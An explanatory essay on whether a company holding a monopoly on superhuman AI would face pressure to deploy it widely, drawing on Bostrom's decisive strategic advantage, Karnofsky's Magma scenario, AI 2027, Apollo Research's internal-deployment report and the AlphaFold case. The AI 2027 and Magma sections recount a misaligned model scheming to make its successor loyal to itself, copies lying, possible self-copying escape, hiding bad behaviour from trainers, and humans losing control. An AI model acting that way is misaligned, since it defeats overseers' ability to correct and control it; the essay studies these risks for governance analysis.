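# Would a sole developer of superhuman AI be pressed to deploy it everywhere?

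## The question and the terms it needs

A sole developer of superhuman AI is a company that, for some months or years, has an AI system far better than both human experts and any rival's system. The case is hypothetical so far, but people who work on AI governance (the study of how companies, states and laws should handle AI) discuss it because a lot would depend on what the company did next. It could keep the system to itself, give a chosen few access, or deploy it in every hospital, bank, ministry and laboratory that asked.

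A developer here is the company or laboratory that trains a model and controls access to it. A "superhuman" system could outperform the best human experts in one field, as chess programs have done for decades, or in nearly all intellectual work. The question is about the second kind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes something close to it under the name "powerful AI". His powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields, uses a computer the way a remote employee would, and works alone on tasks that take weeks. The hardware that trained it can also run millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Copying makes it practical to deploy the system everywhere. A brilliant lawyer can only take so many cases, while a system like this could handle most of a country's cases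 and still have copies free for other work.

### Two claims, and two strengths of one of them

The worry about a sole developer rests on two claims, that outsiders would push the developer to deploy widely and that its monopoly would last long enough for this to matter. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. If rivals catch up in three months, most hospitals will choose among several systems, and the developer will have faced the temptations of a monopoly only briefly. If the monopoly lasts five years but the developer does better by using the system privately, the wide deployment never happens, though something else might, as the discussion of strategic advantage below explains.

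The claims are also slightly in tension, because the conditions that prolong the monopoly remove some of the pressure to deploy. A rival close behind gives a developer a strong reason to ship early, but a developer with a five-year lead has time for another six months of testing.

Deployment pressure means any incentive or demand that makes a developer worse off for keeping a model out of use in some field. On a weak reading of the pressure claim, the developer would meet such pressure in many fields, which is close to a truism for anything valuable. On a strong reading, it would meet pressure too strong to resist in every field. The strong reading is false if there is even one field where few people want the system, or where the developer can hold out without serious harm to itself. The two readings are easy to confuse because a long list of eager customers looks like evidence for both.

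A company can also be under pressure to deploy and still hold back. Anthropic did so in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, when it paused general release of new advanced models and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Even if a developer does release a system, that doesn't guarantee diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across firms, professions and public bodies. For example, every hospital in a country might have access to a system that few doctors ever use.

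### Why writers on catastrophic risk care

One concern is undetected faults. Amodei writes that problems could arise during training and not show up in testing or small-scale use, because models are known to behave differently in different circumstances. Copies of one model share its faults. Suppose ten fields each rely on a separate system, and each system has a 1 in 100 chance of hiding a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten fields have one is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If all ten fields instead rely on a single system with the same 1 in 100 chance, the expected number of faulty fields is still 0.1, but the chance that all ten are faulty at once rises to 1 in 100. Real rival models share methods and training data, so their faults would overlap and the difference would be smaller. With a single system, one repair also fixes a fault everywhere, provided somebody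 notices it.

Dependence makes a faulty model harder to fix. A bank that has dismissed its credit analysts cannot switch the system off and keep lending. Once enough institutions depend on the model in this way, withdrawing it also does damage, and the firm that runs it can charge almost any price.

Amodei lists two separate worries about power and wealth. A "rogue corporate actor" might use such a system to dominate the world, and a system that only took part peacefully in the economy might still concentrate wealth radically. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also says it does not want power gathered among a few companies, governments or individuals, according to its *built for broad benefit*. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders wrote in November 2026 that they would rather have many successful companies than a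 race with a sole winner. Such statements are easy for a company to make while it still has rivals.

These concerns remain even if the developer does not release the system. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* paraphrases an Anthropic spokesperson as telling the news site Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Access, lead and monopoly

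A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. General release means making a model available to the public or to any paying customer, as with a chatbot that anyone can subscribe to. Restricted access means making it available only to organisations that the developer or a government has chosen, as when a company gives a model skilled at finding security flaws to a short list of software firms. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Amodei's remark that AI now writes much of the code at Anthropic describes internal deployment.

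The categories can overlap within one product. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 while restricting some of its strongest cyber functions.

A lead is the time a rival needs to match what the first developer can do. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A monopoly is the period in which no rival has a system of comparable capability. If a developer reached some ability in January and the fastest rival reached it in October, the monopoly lasted nine months, regardless of how far behind the other rivals were.

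Rivals can shorten a developer's lead without repeating its research. They can steal the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Wide deployment supplies those outputs, so a developer that gives in to pressure to deploy widely may shorten its own monopoly. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models that then speed up the next round, may favour the leader.

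### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) summarizes this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. One member of the group offered the example of the United States in 1945, when it had the world's only atomic bombs. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing to Germany. Grace added that even if the bomb could have given the country control of the world, a handful of people inside the project would have struggled to take that control for themselves. That point is the more relevant one when a company holds the advantage.

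Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it.

Bostrom's argument depends on how a lead in time converts into a lead in capability. According to Grace's summary, leading projects in the past have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup> times as capable as its competitor. With yearly doubling, a three-month lead is an advantage of about 19 per cent, which a determined competitor can tolerate. With monthly doubling, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable. When progress is fast, a project that starts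 only slightly late might therefore still be far inferior when the leader reaches superhuman AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the same post. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world because a small group with a better tool still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. The group therefore sells or leases the tool, which becomes more useful as it is deployed at larger scale. To outcompete the rest of the world, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. He added in the comments that even that jump would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that he thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's.

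A larger team needs a smaller jump, and AI developers have grown a great deal since 2014. A company with a budget of a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredth of the multiple. This weakens Christiano's number more than his reasoning about selling. That reasoning supports the pressure claim, since it says a sole developer deploys widely because that is where the gains are.

Grace was less sure that the developer would have much of a decision to make. She expected either selling or hoarding to be obviously better in the circumstances, and observed that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have saved it for a power grab. She also argued that copies of one AI might do more than the rest of humanity together without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties control different copies. A company that rents access from its own servers, on terms it can revoke, keeps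 much more control than one that sells copies outright.

### What pushes, and what holds back

Five sources of pressure come up again and again.

- Buyers want a better system for their own work, and they fear that a competitor will get it first.
- Investors want a return. Each new capability can help justify funding rounds, infrastructure commitments or a stock market listing, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* observes.
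- People who would be helped, patients above all, lose something with every month of delay. Their claim is moral as much as commercial.
- Governments increasingly see advanced AI as important to national security and economic competitiveness, in OpenAI's account as People Matters gives it. They can be customers, and they can also give orders.
- Rivals have no equal system during a monopoly, by definition. They can still make waiting expensive, because customers won before they arrive may stay.

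Against these stand four forces.

- Doubts about safety give the developer its own reason to wait. A bad failure could harm people and also ruin the company.
- Computing power is scarce. Millions of copies is still a finite number, and chips that serve customers are not available for training the next model.
- Law can forbid a use or make the developer pay for harm. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority able to restrict deployment, and Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would let regulators block releases, as Mathur reports.
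- The system may be worth more at home, where it can speed up the developer's research or run businesses of its own. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, remarked in September 2026 that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public while research went on, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### What can count as evidence

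As of December 2026, no company has publicly shown a system that is superhuman at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI has come closest to claiming one. At the Astra launch, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Goldstuck reports that when they pressed him, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", though he personally thought Astra qualified.

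Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks in real software, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. People would miss some of those tasks too, so the scores do not show that the model is below human level. But it would be odd for a system better than the best experts at nearly everything to fail this often. Astra's most striking result was 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The score fell to 62.7 per cent on the test's neutral software setup, and the test's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. Astra also had competition, since the index of the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, which Goldstuck cites, did not rank it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

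The word "publicly" matters here because unreleased models at both companies are reportedly far more capable than the public ones (Business Today, *'Stop training new models'*). Still, Amodei said on 30 November that current models cannot yet create their successors without human involvement (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that society would "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become (post reproduced in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Both men presumably know what their companies' unreleased models can do, but they also have reasons to choose their words carefully.

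There is no direct case to study, so the evidence has to come from cases that resemble it in part. Researchers have written scenarios about a single leading developer, including the fictional companies Magma and OpenBrain. In a scenario, they can specify the exact situation in question and trace the incentives step by step, which no real case allows. Because they also choose the ending, a scenario can show that a path is coherent but not how likely anyone is to take it.

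Systems that are superhuman in a single field already exist, and some had no equal for a time. These cases show what the holders of a monopoly did with it and how long rivals took to catch up, but not whether any company could refuse the combined demand of a hundred fields.

Frontier models that developers have withheld are in one respect the closest precedent for a sole developer, because the companies concerned face pressure from paying customers, impatient shareholders and governments. But these companies have rivals who are months behind at most, which probably makes holding back harder than it would be for a sole developer. Their models are also much less useful than a system superhuman in nearly all work would be, which makes holding back easier. A company's decision to hold out for six weeks or to give in therefore doesn't show whether a sole developer could hold out for a year.

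## Two scenarios of a single leading developer

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what a fictional company called Magma should do, given good intentions and a long lead. In 2025 a group of forecasters described another fictional company, OpenBrain, which has a shorter lead and behaves as they think a real company would. Karnofsky wants Magma to deploy widely once it can do so safely, and OpenBrain also ends up deploying widely. In both scenarios, surprisingly little of the pressure to deploy comes from customers.

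### Magma and the deployment problem

*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) describes a scenario in which a developer, Magma, has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Transformative AI here means, roughly, systems that could automate scientific and technological progress. Magma has more than six months, but less than two years, before there is much chance of anyone else deploying something similar.

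Magma can't easily tell whether its system is aligned and behaves as its developers intend, or misaligned and pursues goals of its own. Training away a model's bad behaviour may only teach the model to hide it until people can no longer stop it. Deploying a misaligned system could cause a global catastrophe, a danger Karnofsky calls "action risk". But if Magma holds back, a less careful company may deploy a dangerous system a few months later, which he calls "inaction risk". The deployment problem is when and how a developer should deploy if it is unsure how safe its own system is and how close others are to building one. His *Racing through a minefield* (2022) compares this problem to a race in which one mine can endanger all the runners.

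At first, Magma has no powerful system that it can trust. Karnofsky wants it to spend this period on alignment research, protecting its model weights, and deals or even mergers with rivals that would let everyone slow down. Once Magma has a system that is both powerful and reliably aligned, he wants it to deploy that system with some urgency. The system could find and patch security holes before a hostile AI exploits them, search for signs of misaligned AI elsewhere, help an international agency enforce limits on dangerous projects, or do alignment research on the next, stronger system.

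Magma might also sell or give away products for a wide range of ordinary economic uses. Karnofsky argues that a misaligned system needs money and allies, which are harder to get in an economy already full of safe systems that are just as capable. This is a safety argument for deploying almost everywhere. Doubts about safety normally give a developer a reason to wait, but a developer that trusts its own system and fears everyone else's has a safety reason to hurry. That reason lasts only while a dangerous competitor is catching up, so if Magma's monopoly were secure, it would have much less need for defensive products.

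Karnofsky doesn't expect ordinary commerce to produce this behaviour. He thinks making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it safe against a rare catastrophe. He also worries that shareholders could sue a standard corporation for giving up profits by withholding a system, even one that poses a risk of global catastrophe. Courts generally give directors wide discretion over business decisions, so the legal threat may be weaker than it sounds. But a board that puts its shareholders first would feel pressure to deploy even without a lawsuit. Karnofsky wants developers to set up governance that could resist this pressure.

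The scenario is a weak test of whether a real company would resist pressure to deploy, because Karnofsky assumes that Magma is a "good actor" that does what it can for humanity. He acknowledges that this assumption is rosy and makes it to bring out as many useful strategies as possible. Magma also has to judge its lead correctly. If it believes it has two years when it has six months, it will wait too long, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it will take needless risks. Karnofsky expects a bias toward going first, since a developer can easily decide that its own systems are safer than other people's.

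It is also unclear how much the extra months would improve safety. In a reply to Karnofsky, *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, one author gave Magma a 25 per cent chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe and the other gave it 56 per cent. They estimated that doubling the effort to reduce the risk would change it by only about 3 per cent or 0.4 per cent in relative terms. These are personal judgements with wide ranges, but if they are even roughly right, a longer lead would add little safety unless Magma can use the time for something better than more of the same work.

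Karnofsky's later views make the lead look even less reassuring. In 2022 he described two companies that would each love to move slowly but race because they fear each other. In July 2025, after joining Anthropic, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he strongly rejected the common picture that everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If developers hurry partly because they want to, removing Magma's rivals would not be enough to make it patient. Anthropic is one of the companies in the race, so Karnofsky can see their motives better than most people can, but he also has a stake in how others see them.

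### What OpenBrain sells and what it keeps

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast in story form that draws on trends, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, a company called OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It concentrates on models that speed up AI research, hoping that recursive self-improvement will lengthen its lead. *AI 2027* tracks this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that the company finds three weeks' worth of better training methods in one week. The multiplier excludes progress from buying more chips.

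| Model | Multiplier | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | 1.5, later 2 | OpenBrain from late 2025; customers from early 2026 |
| Agent-1-mini | not given | Customers from late 2026, at a tenth of the cost of Agent-1 |
| Agent-2 | 3 | OpenBrain from January 2027; a few dozen officials know its full abilities |
| Agent-3 | 4 in March 2027, 10 by June | OpenBrain; close allies of the United States get limited access in August |
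| Agent-3-mini | not given | The public from July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | about 50 | OpenBrain only, from September 2027 |

OpenBrain releases each model when competitors are catching up. In early 2026 several public models match Agent-0, its older product, and it responds by releasing Agent-1. It releases Agent-1-mini when others seem to be catching up again. In July 2027 the trailing American companies release systems close to what OpenBrain had privately in January, so OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and starts selling Agent-3-mini. Between releases it keeps its best models internal. It withholds Agent-2 partly because the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. But the scenario puts "responsibly" in scare quotes when describing this decision, since the company would rather use Agent-2 for research anyway.

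OpenBrain can sell to nearly everyone without releasing its best system. Agent-3-mini is weaker than Agent-3 but still better than the typical OpenBrain employee, which is good enough for most office work. A real sole developer could do the same, deploying a good enough model everywhere and keeping the superhuman system for internal use. Customers would have little basis for demanding a model they had never seen.

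A week before releasing the weaker model, OpenBrain gives it to outside evaluators. One of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs in designing them. OpenBrain releases the model anyway. The scenario treats the immediate risk as tolerable because the model resists attempts to trick it into misbehaving and its weights stay on the company's servers.

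The government's use grows separately. The US Department of Defense starts buying from OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, although its procurement rules slow the process. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company. Officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse at it than the best humans, but thousands of copies can work at once. China then steals the model's weights, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

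By August the White House has a contingency plan to give OpenBrain its American competitors' data centres under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government, which began as a customer, is now closer to a partner that can give orders. When Agent-3-mini comes out, 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove. People can eagerly buy a product for work and still want politicians to rein in its maker.

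### The two endings

Agent-4 is misaligned, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. Researchers find troubling but circumstantial evidence of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Under public pressure, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether to stop using the model. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind. With a multiplier of 25, which OpenBrain had in August, two months contain about four years of ordinary progress in training methods, so the committee members who want to keep using the model have a reasonable case.

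In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and in December 2027 reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every intellectual task. People lose control of this AI.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The alignment team locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, catches separate copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the model down. OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, which reasons in plain English that people can check. Safer-1 has a multiplier of only 20, compared with the 70 Agent-4 had reached, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent. The president rescues OpenBrain by using the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AI projects of five American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.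 By February 2028 its newest model, Safer-3, has a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150.

The slowdown delays wide deployment by only a few months. When leaders ask Safer-3 for advice, it warns that China will gain an overwhelming advantage if it deploys AI aggressively in its economy and military while the United States holds its own AI back. Both countries open special economic zones where AI systems can build robots without the usual regulations. OpenBrain starts buying and converting car factories, and forecasters in the story expect production to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

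Without DeepCent in the story, most of this pressure to deploy would disappear. "AI 2027" makes a good case that a leader with a rival two months behind would deploy aggressively, but that leader is not a monopolist. A real monopolist would face only the weaker pressures that the story mentions in passing, such as customers who want cheap office work and investors who want to be part of the boom.

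AI 2027 calls its own task "impossible" and describes everything after 2026 as much less grounded than what comes before. Its writers think progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower. The year 2027 was their single most likely date for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely way for humans to remain in control, but they do not recommend it as a plan.

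### How the forecast had held up by early 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, checked its predictions for 2025 on the blog of their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though a simple mean over the individual predictions gives 75 per cent. At the 65 per cent pace, the climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

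OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. But the speed-up of AI research from AI fell behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had come to think they overestimated it at the start. Both errors make selling AI look better relative to keeping it for the developer's own research.

AI 2027's assumption about OpenBrain's lead has held up worst, at least for the question of monopoly. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead, but its authors later estimated that the top American companies were zero to two months apart. In the story, OpenBrain has a private automated coder about six months before the first similar American product appears. With a two-month gap, that product would have appeared around March 2027, and judging by its usual reaction to competitors, OpenBrain would have put something better on sale that spring.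 So in the same story with the leads of early 2026, OpenBrain would sell more and spend much less time alone at the top. Restoring the longer leads would take a large research speed-up.

### The case for selling nothing

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that a leader may come to prefer deploying its AI only internally. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. If a model can do their job, a company with hundreds of researchers could suddenly have the equivalent of tens of millions. Income from selling access might look trivial next to the progress this workforce could make.

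Their other argument is that competitors can buy access to a public model and use it to speed up their own work. If the first company to reach AGI gains an advantage that nobody can overcome, the leader would do better to keep rivals away from its systems until it reaches AGI. Secrecy may also slow rivals down, since they won't hurry to match a model they don't know about.

The report gives some examples of companies that waited. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These delays are fairly ordinary, and OpenAI eventually released both of its models. A better example is Safe Superintelligence, which says superintelligence will be its only product. This suggests it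 will keep everything it builds along the way internal. But this is only a plan, and the company has yet to show it can resist pressure from its investors. Stix and colleagues say they found only limited public evidence.

Their phrase "winner takes all" also covers two different prizes, a large market and reaching AGI first. They take the phrase partly from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, where it describes normal economics. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering a query costs a few cents, so whoever is ahead can cheaply serve an enormous market and has a reason to sell to as many people as possible. Only the prize of reaching AGI first gives a company a reason to withhold its AI.

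The "tens of millions of researchers" are also open to doubt, and the best evidence comes from *AI 2027* itself. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but the pace of progress in training methods only quadruples. The copies run short of useful coding to do, and later models spend much of their time waiting for computing power to run experiments. Ten million researchers sharing one laboratory would spend most of their time waiting too.

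A leading developer also has to pay for its laboratory. In 2026 OpenBrain earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing. If it stopped selling, investors or a government would have to provide nearly all of that money, and either would want something in return. A leader close enough to AGI might well persuade them, but one still three years away would find it harder and would probably need its customers.

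Internal deployment removes some outside checks. Stix and colleagues note that companies have weaker incentives to make a model safe for their own staff than for paying customers, whose complaints would damage the company's reputation. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain promises to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. But the agreement counts only external deployment, so the institute is not told about the most important models.

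### Renting out computing power or keeping it

The disagreement is about how much a developer can extend its lead by using computing power that it could otherwise rent out. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this trade-off.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and a 6-month lead. Each unit that it rents out, with its model running on it, earns 1 a month for as long as the lead lasts. Every 10 units that it puts into research add *m* months to the lead. If the developer keeps *x* units for research, it earns

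(100 − *x*)(6 + *mx*/10).

The first bracket is the number of units on rent and the second is the length of the lead in months. Moving the first unit into research costs 6, because the developer gives up six months of rent on it. The lead grows by *m*/10 months, during which nearly 100 other units keep earning rent, so the gain is about 10*m*. Research therefore pays only if *m* is more than 0.6. Above that point, setting the derivative to zero gives the best choice, *x* = 50 − 30/*m*.

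| Months of lead added per 10 units (*m*) | Best number of units to keep (*x*) | Lead in months | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or less | 0 | 6 | 600 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 640 |
| 2 | 35 | 13 | 845 |
| 5 | 44 | 28 | 1,568 |

However productive research becomes, the best *x* never goes above 50, because a long lead earns this developer nothing unless it has units to rent out while the lead lasts. The best choice earns only about 7 per cent more than renting out everything when *m* is 1, but more than two and a half times as much when *m* is 5, so a company that underestimates its own research could lose a lot by renting out every unit. Even then, a developer that cares about earnings should rent out more than half of its units, and Stix and colleagues need something outside this model to arrive at exclusive internal deployment.

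Distillation gives the developer some reason to keep more units. Suppose every 10 rented units also shorten the lead by 0.2 months, because rivals train their own models on the outputs. With *m* at 1, the developer should then keep about 33 units instead of 20. If distillation shortens the lead fast enough, the ceiling of 50 kept units disappears too. The developer would also keep more units if it could earn more than 1 a month from each by running its own businesses on them.

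A developer that wants power or a permanent lead doesn't need to maximize its rent. It could put all 100 units into research. With *m* at 2, that gives it a lead of 26 months but no income, so it would need a patient backer. A less extreme version is more worrying. Suppose the developer believes that a 20-month lead would put it permanently out of reach. It can get that lead by keeping 70 units for research and renting out the other 30. Over 20 months, those 30 units earn 600, the same as renting out all 100 for six months. But its monthly income would fall from 100 to 30, and it would have to persuade its investors to accept that.

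## Science: AlphaFold and the proofs from unreleased models

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has twice had a system that predicted protein shapes better than any other method. Both times, scientists wanted access but had little money to offer, and outsiders had something close to the system within about half a year. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic shared proofs with mathematicians but did not release the models that had helped find them.

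### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs will stick to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. Predicting a protein's structure means calculating, from the order alone, where its atoms end up.

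Every two years a contest called CASP tests such predictions. The organisers hand out amino acid sequences whose shapes a laboratory has worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answer. The main score runs from 0 to 100:

(*P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>4</sub> + *P*<sub>8</sub>) / 4

Here *P*<sub>1</sub> is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within 1 ångström of their true position, *P*<sub>2</sub> the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. A prediction with 80, 92, 98 and 100 per cent within the four distances scores 92.5.

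AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 at the fourteenth contest, CASP14, whose results came out on 30 November 2020. Biologists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. The organisers rank teams by adding up how far each one beats the average entry on each protein. By that measure AlphaFold 2 scored 244 and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, scored 91. In DeepMind's later paper in *Nature*, the typical error was 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 for the next best method.

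DeepMind outlined its method in a short talk but released no code. Baker's group used the outline to build RoseTTAFold and posted a paper on it in mid-June 2021. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but came much closer than any other system had. A few days later DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that a full paper and open code would follow. Both teams published on 15 July, and DeepMind released its code that day. It therefore took about six and a half months for a rival to come close to AlphaFold 2, and about seven and a half for outsiders to be able to run the original.

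DeepMind was already planning to publish when Baker's group posted its RoseTTAFold paper, since *Nature* had received DeepMind's manuscript a month earlier, on 11 May. RoseTTAFold may still have affected how much DeepMind released and how soon. Academic biologists also put pressure on DeepMind. They could offer scientific credit and thousands of users who would test the system on real problems. Their only threat was to do without DeepMind, and RoseTTAFold made that threat believable. The credit proved valuable, since Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

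In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute also opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures. A year later they expanded it to more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein then known. The code had already been public for a year, so DeepMind had little exclusivity left to lose, but the database did a lot to spread AlphaFold's use because biologists could now look up a structure without knowing how to run the software.

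Baker's group caught up so fast partly because the training data was already public. Laboratories had been depositing structures in the open Protein Data Bank for about fifty years. An academic group could also afford the computing. A rival to a sole developer of general superhuman AI would probably have neither advantage, so half a year is a poor guide to how long the developer's monopoly would last.

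### AlphaFold 3 and the drug business

In November 2021, four months after AlphaFold's code came out, Google's parent company Alphabet announced Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Hassabis also runs. DeepMind now had a sister company that could lose money if DeepMind gave its tools away.

DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The new system could predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. This time the paper described the algorithm but included no code. Researchers could use a free website, but only for non-commercial work and at first for only ten predictions a day. The site offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so nobody could use it to try out a new drug.

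More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*, whose editors normally expect authors to share their code. The signatories argued that nobody could properly test or build on the paper's claims. They weren't paying customers, so they couldn't threaten to stop buying, but they could embarrass both the journal and DeepMind. Within days DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November. Academics could apply for the model weights, but companies couldn't.

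The protest won access to AlphaFold 3 for academics. Companies and other users got similar models from DeepMind's competitors. The Chinese company Baidu released a reproduction that summer. In September the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which it reported to be about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, and let even commercial drug researchers use it free on a website. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed in November with Boltz-1, whose licence allows commercial use. So a comparable rival appeared about four months after AlphaFold 3, and DeepMind shared the code after about six.

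DeepMind was noticeably less generous with the same kind of tool once it had a drug business to protect, and Isomorphic has been less generous still. In February 2026, Isomorphic published a technical report on a newer system, its Drug Design Engine, which it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how drug molecules bind to proteins. The report gave benchmark results, but no code, no weights and too little of the method for anyone to rebuild the system. DeepMind's 2024 paper had described its method in enough detail for rivals to follow, but they have to work out this one for themselves. Outsiders also can't tell whether Isomorphic has a lead, or how large it is, because they have only the company's own tests.

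Drug discovery gives Isomorphic a good reason for secrecy. If twenty companies use one tool to look for a drug against the same protein, only a few will get a valuable patent, and none will pay much for a tool the other nineteen also have. A company that has the tool to itself can patent the molecules it finds, and a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. In January 2024 the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic $82.5 million up front and up to about $2.9 billion more if their joint projects succeed, which depends on drugs that still have to get through clinical trials.

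Investors usually push a developer to sell access. But Isomorphic raised $600 million in 2025, mostly to improve its models and develop its own drugs, and those investors would probably be alarmed if it released its engine. A sole developer of general superhuman AI would be in the same position in any field where it could use the system to make something more valuable than access. It would still serve the field, but as a competitor or partner of the existing firms instead of their supplier.

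### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had been publishing mathematics from unreleased models for months before the large release of October 2026. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described ten results on long-standing problems and mentioned a disproof from May. The ten results came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI then called its next major model (Willison, 2026). Astra reached its first customers about a month later, so the results previewed a product.

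The next model has stayed inside the company for longer. It began training on 28 August, and on 21 September OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* credited it with solving more than 100 open problems. The company said the model had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an "internal frontier model". The company says it is working to release the model responsibly but has given no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

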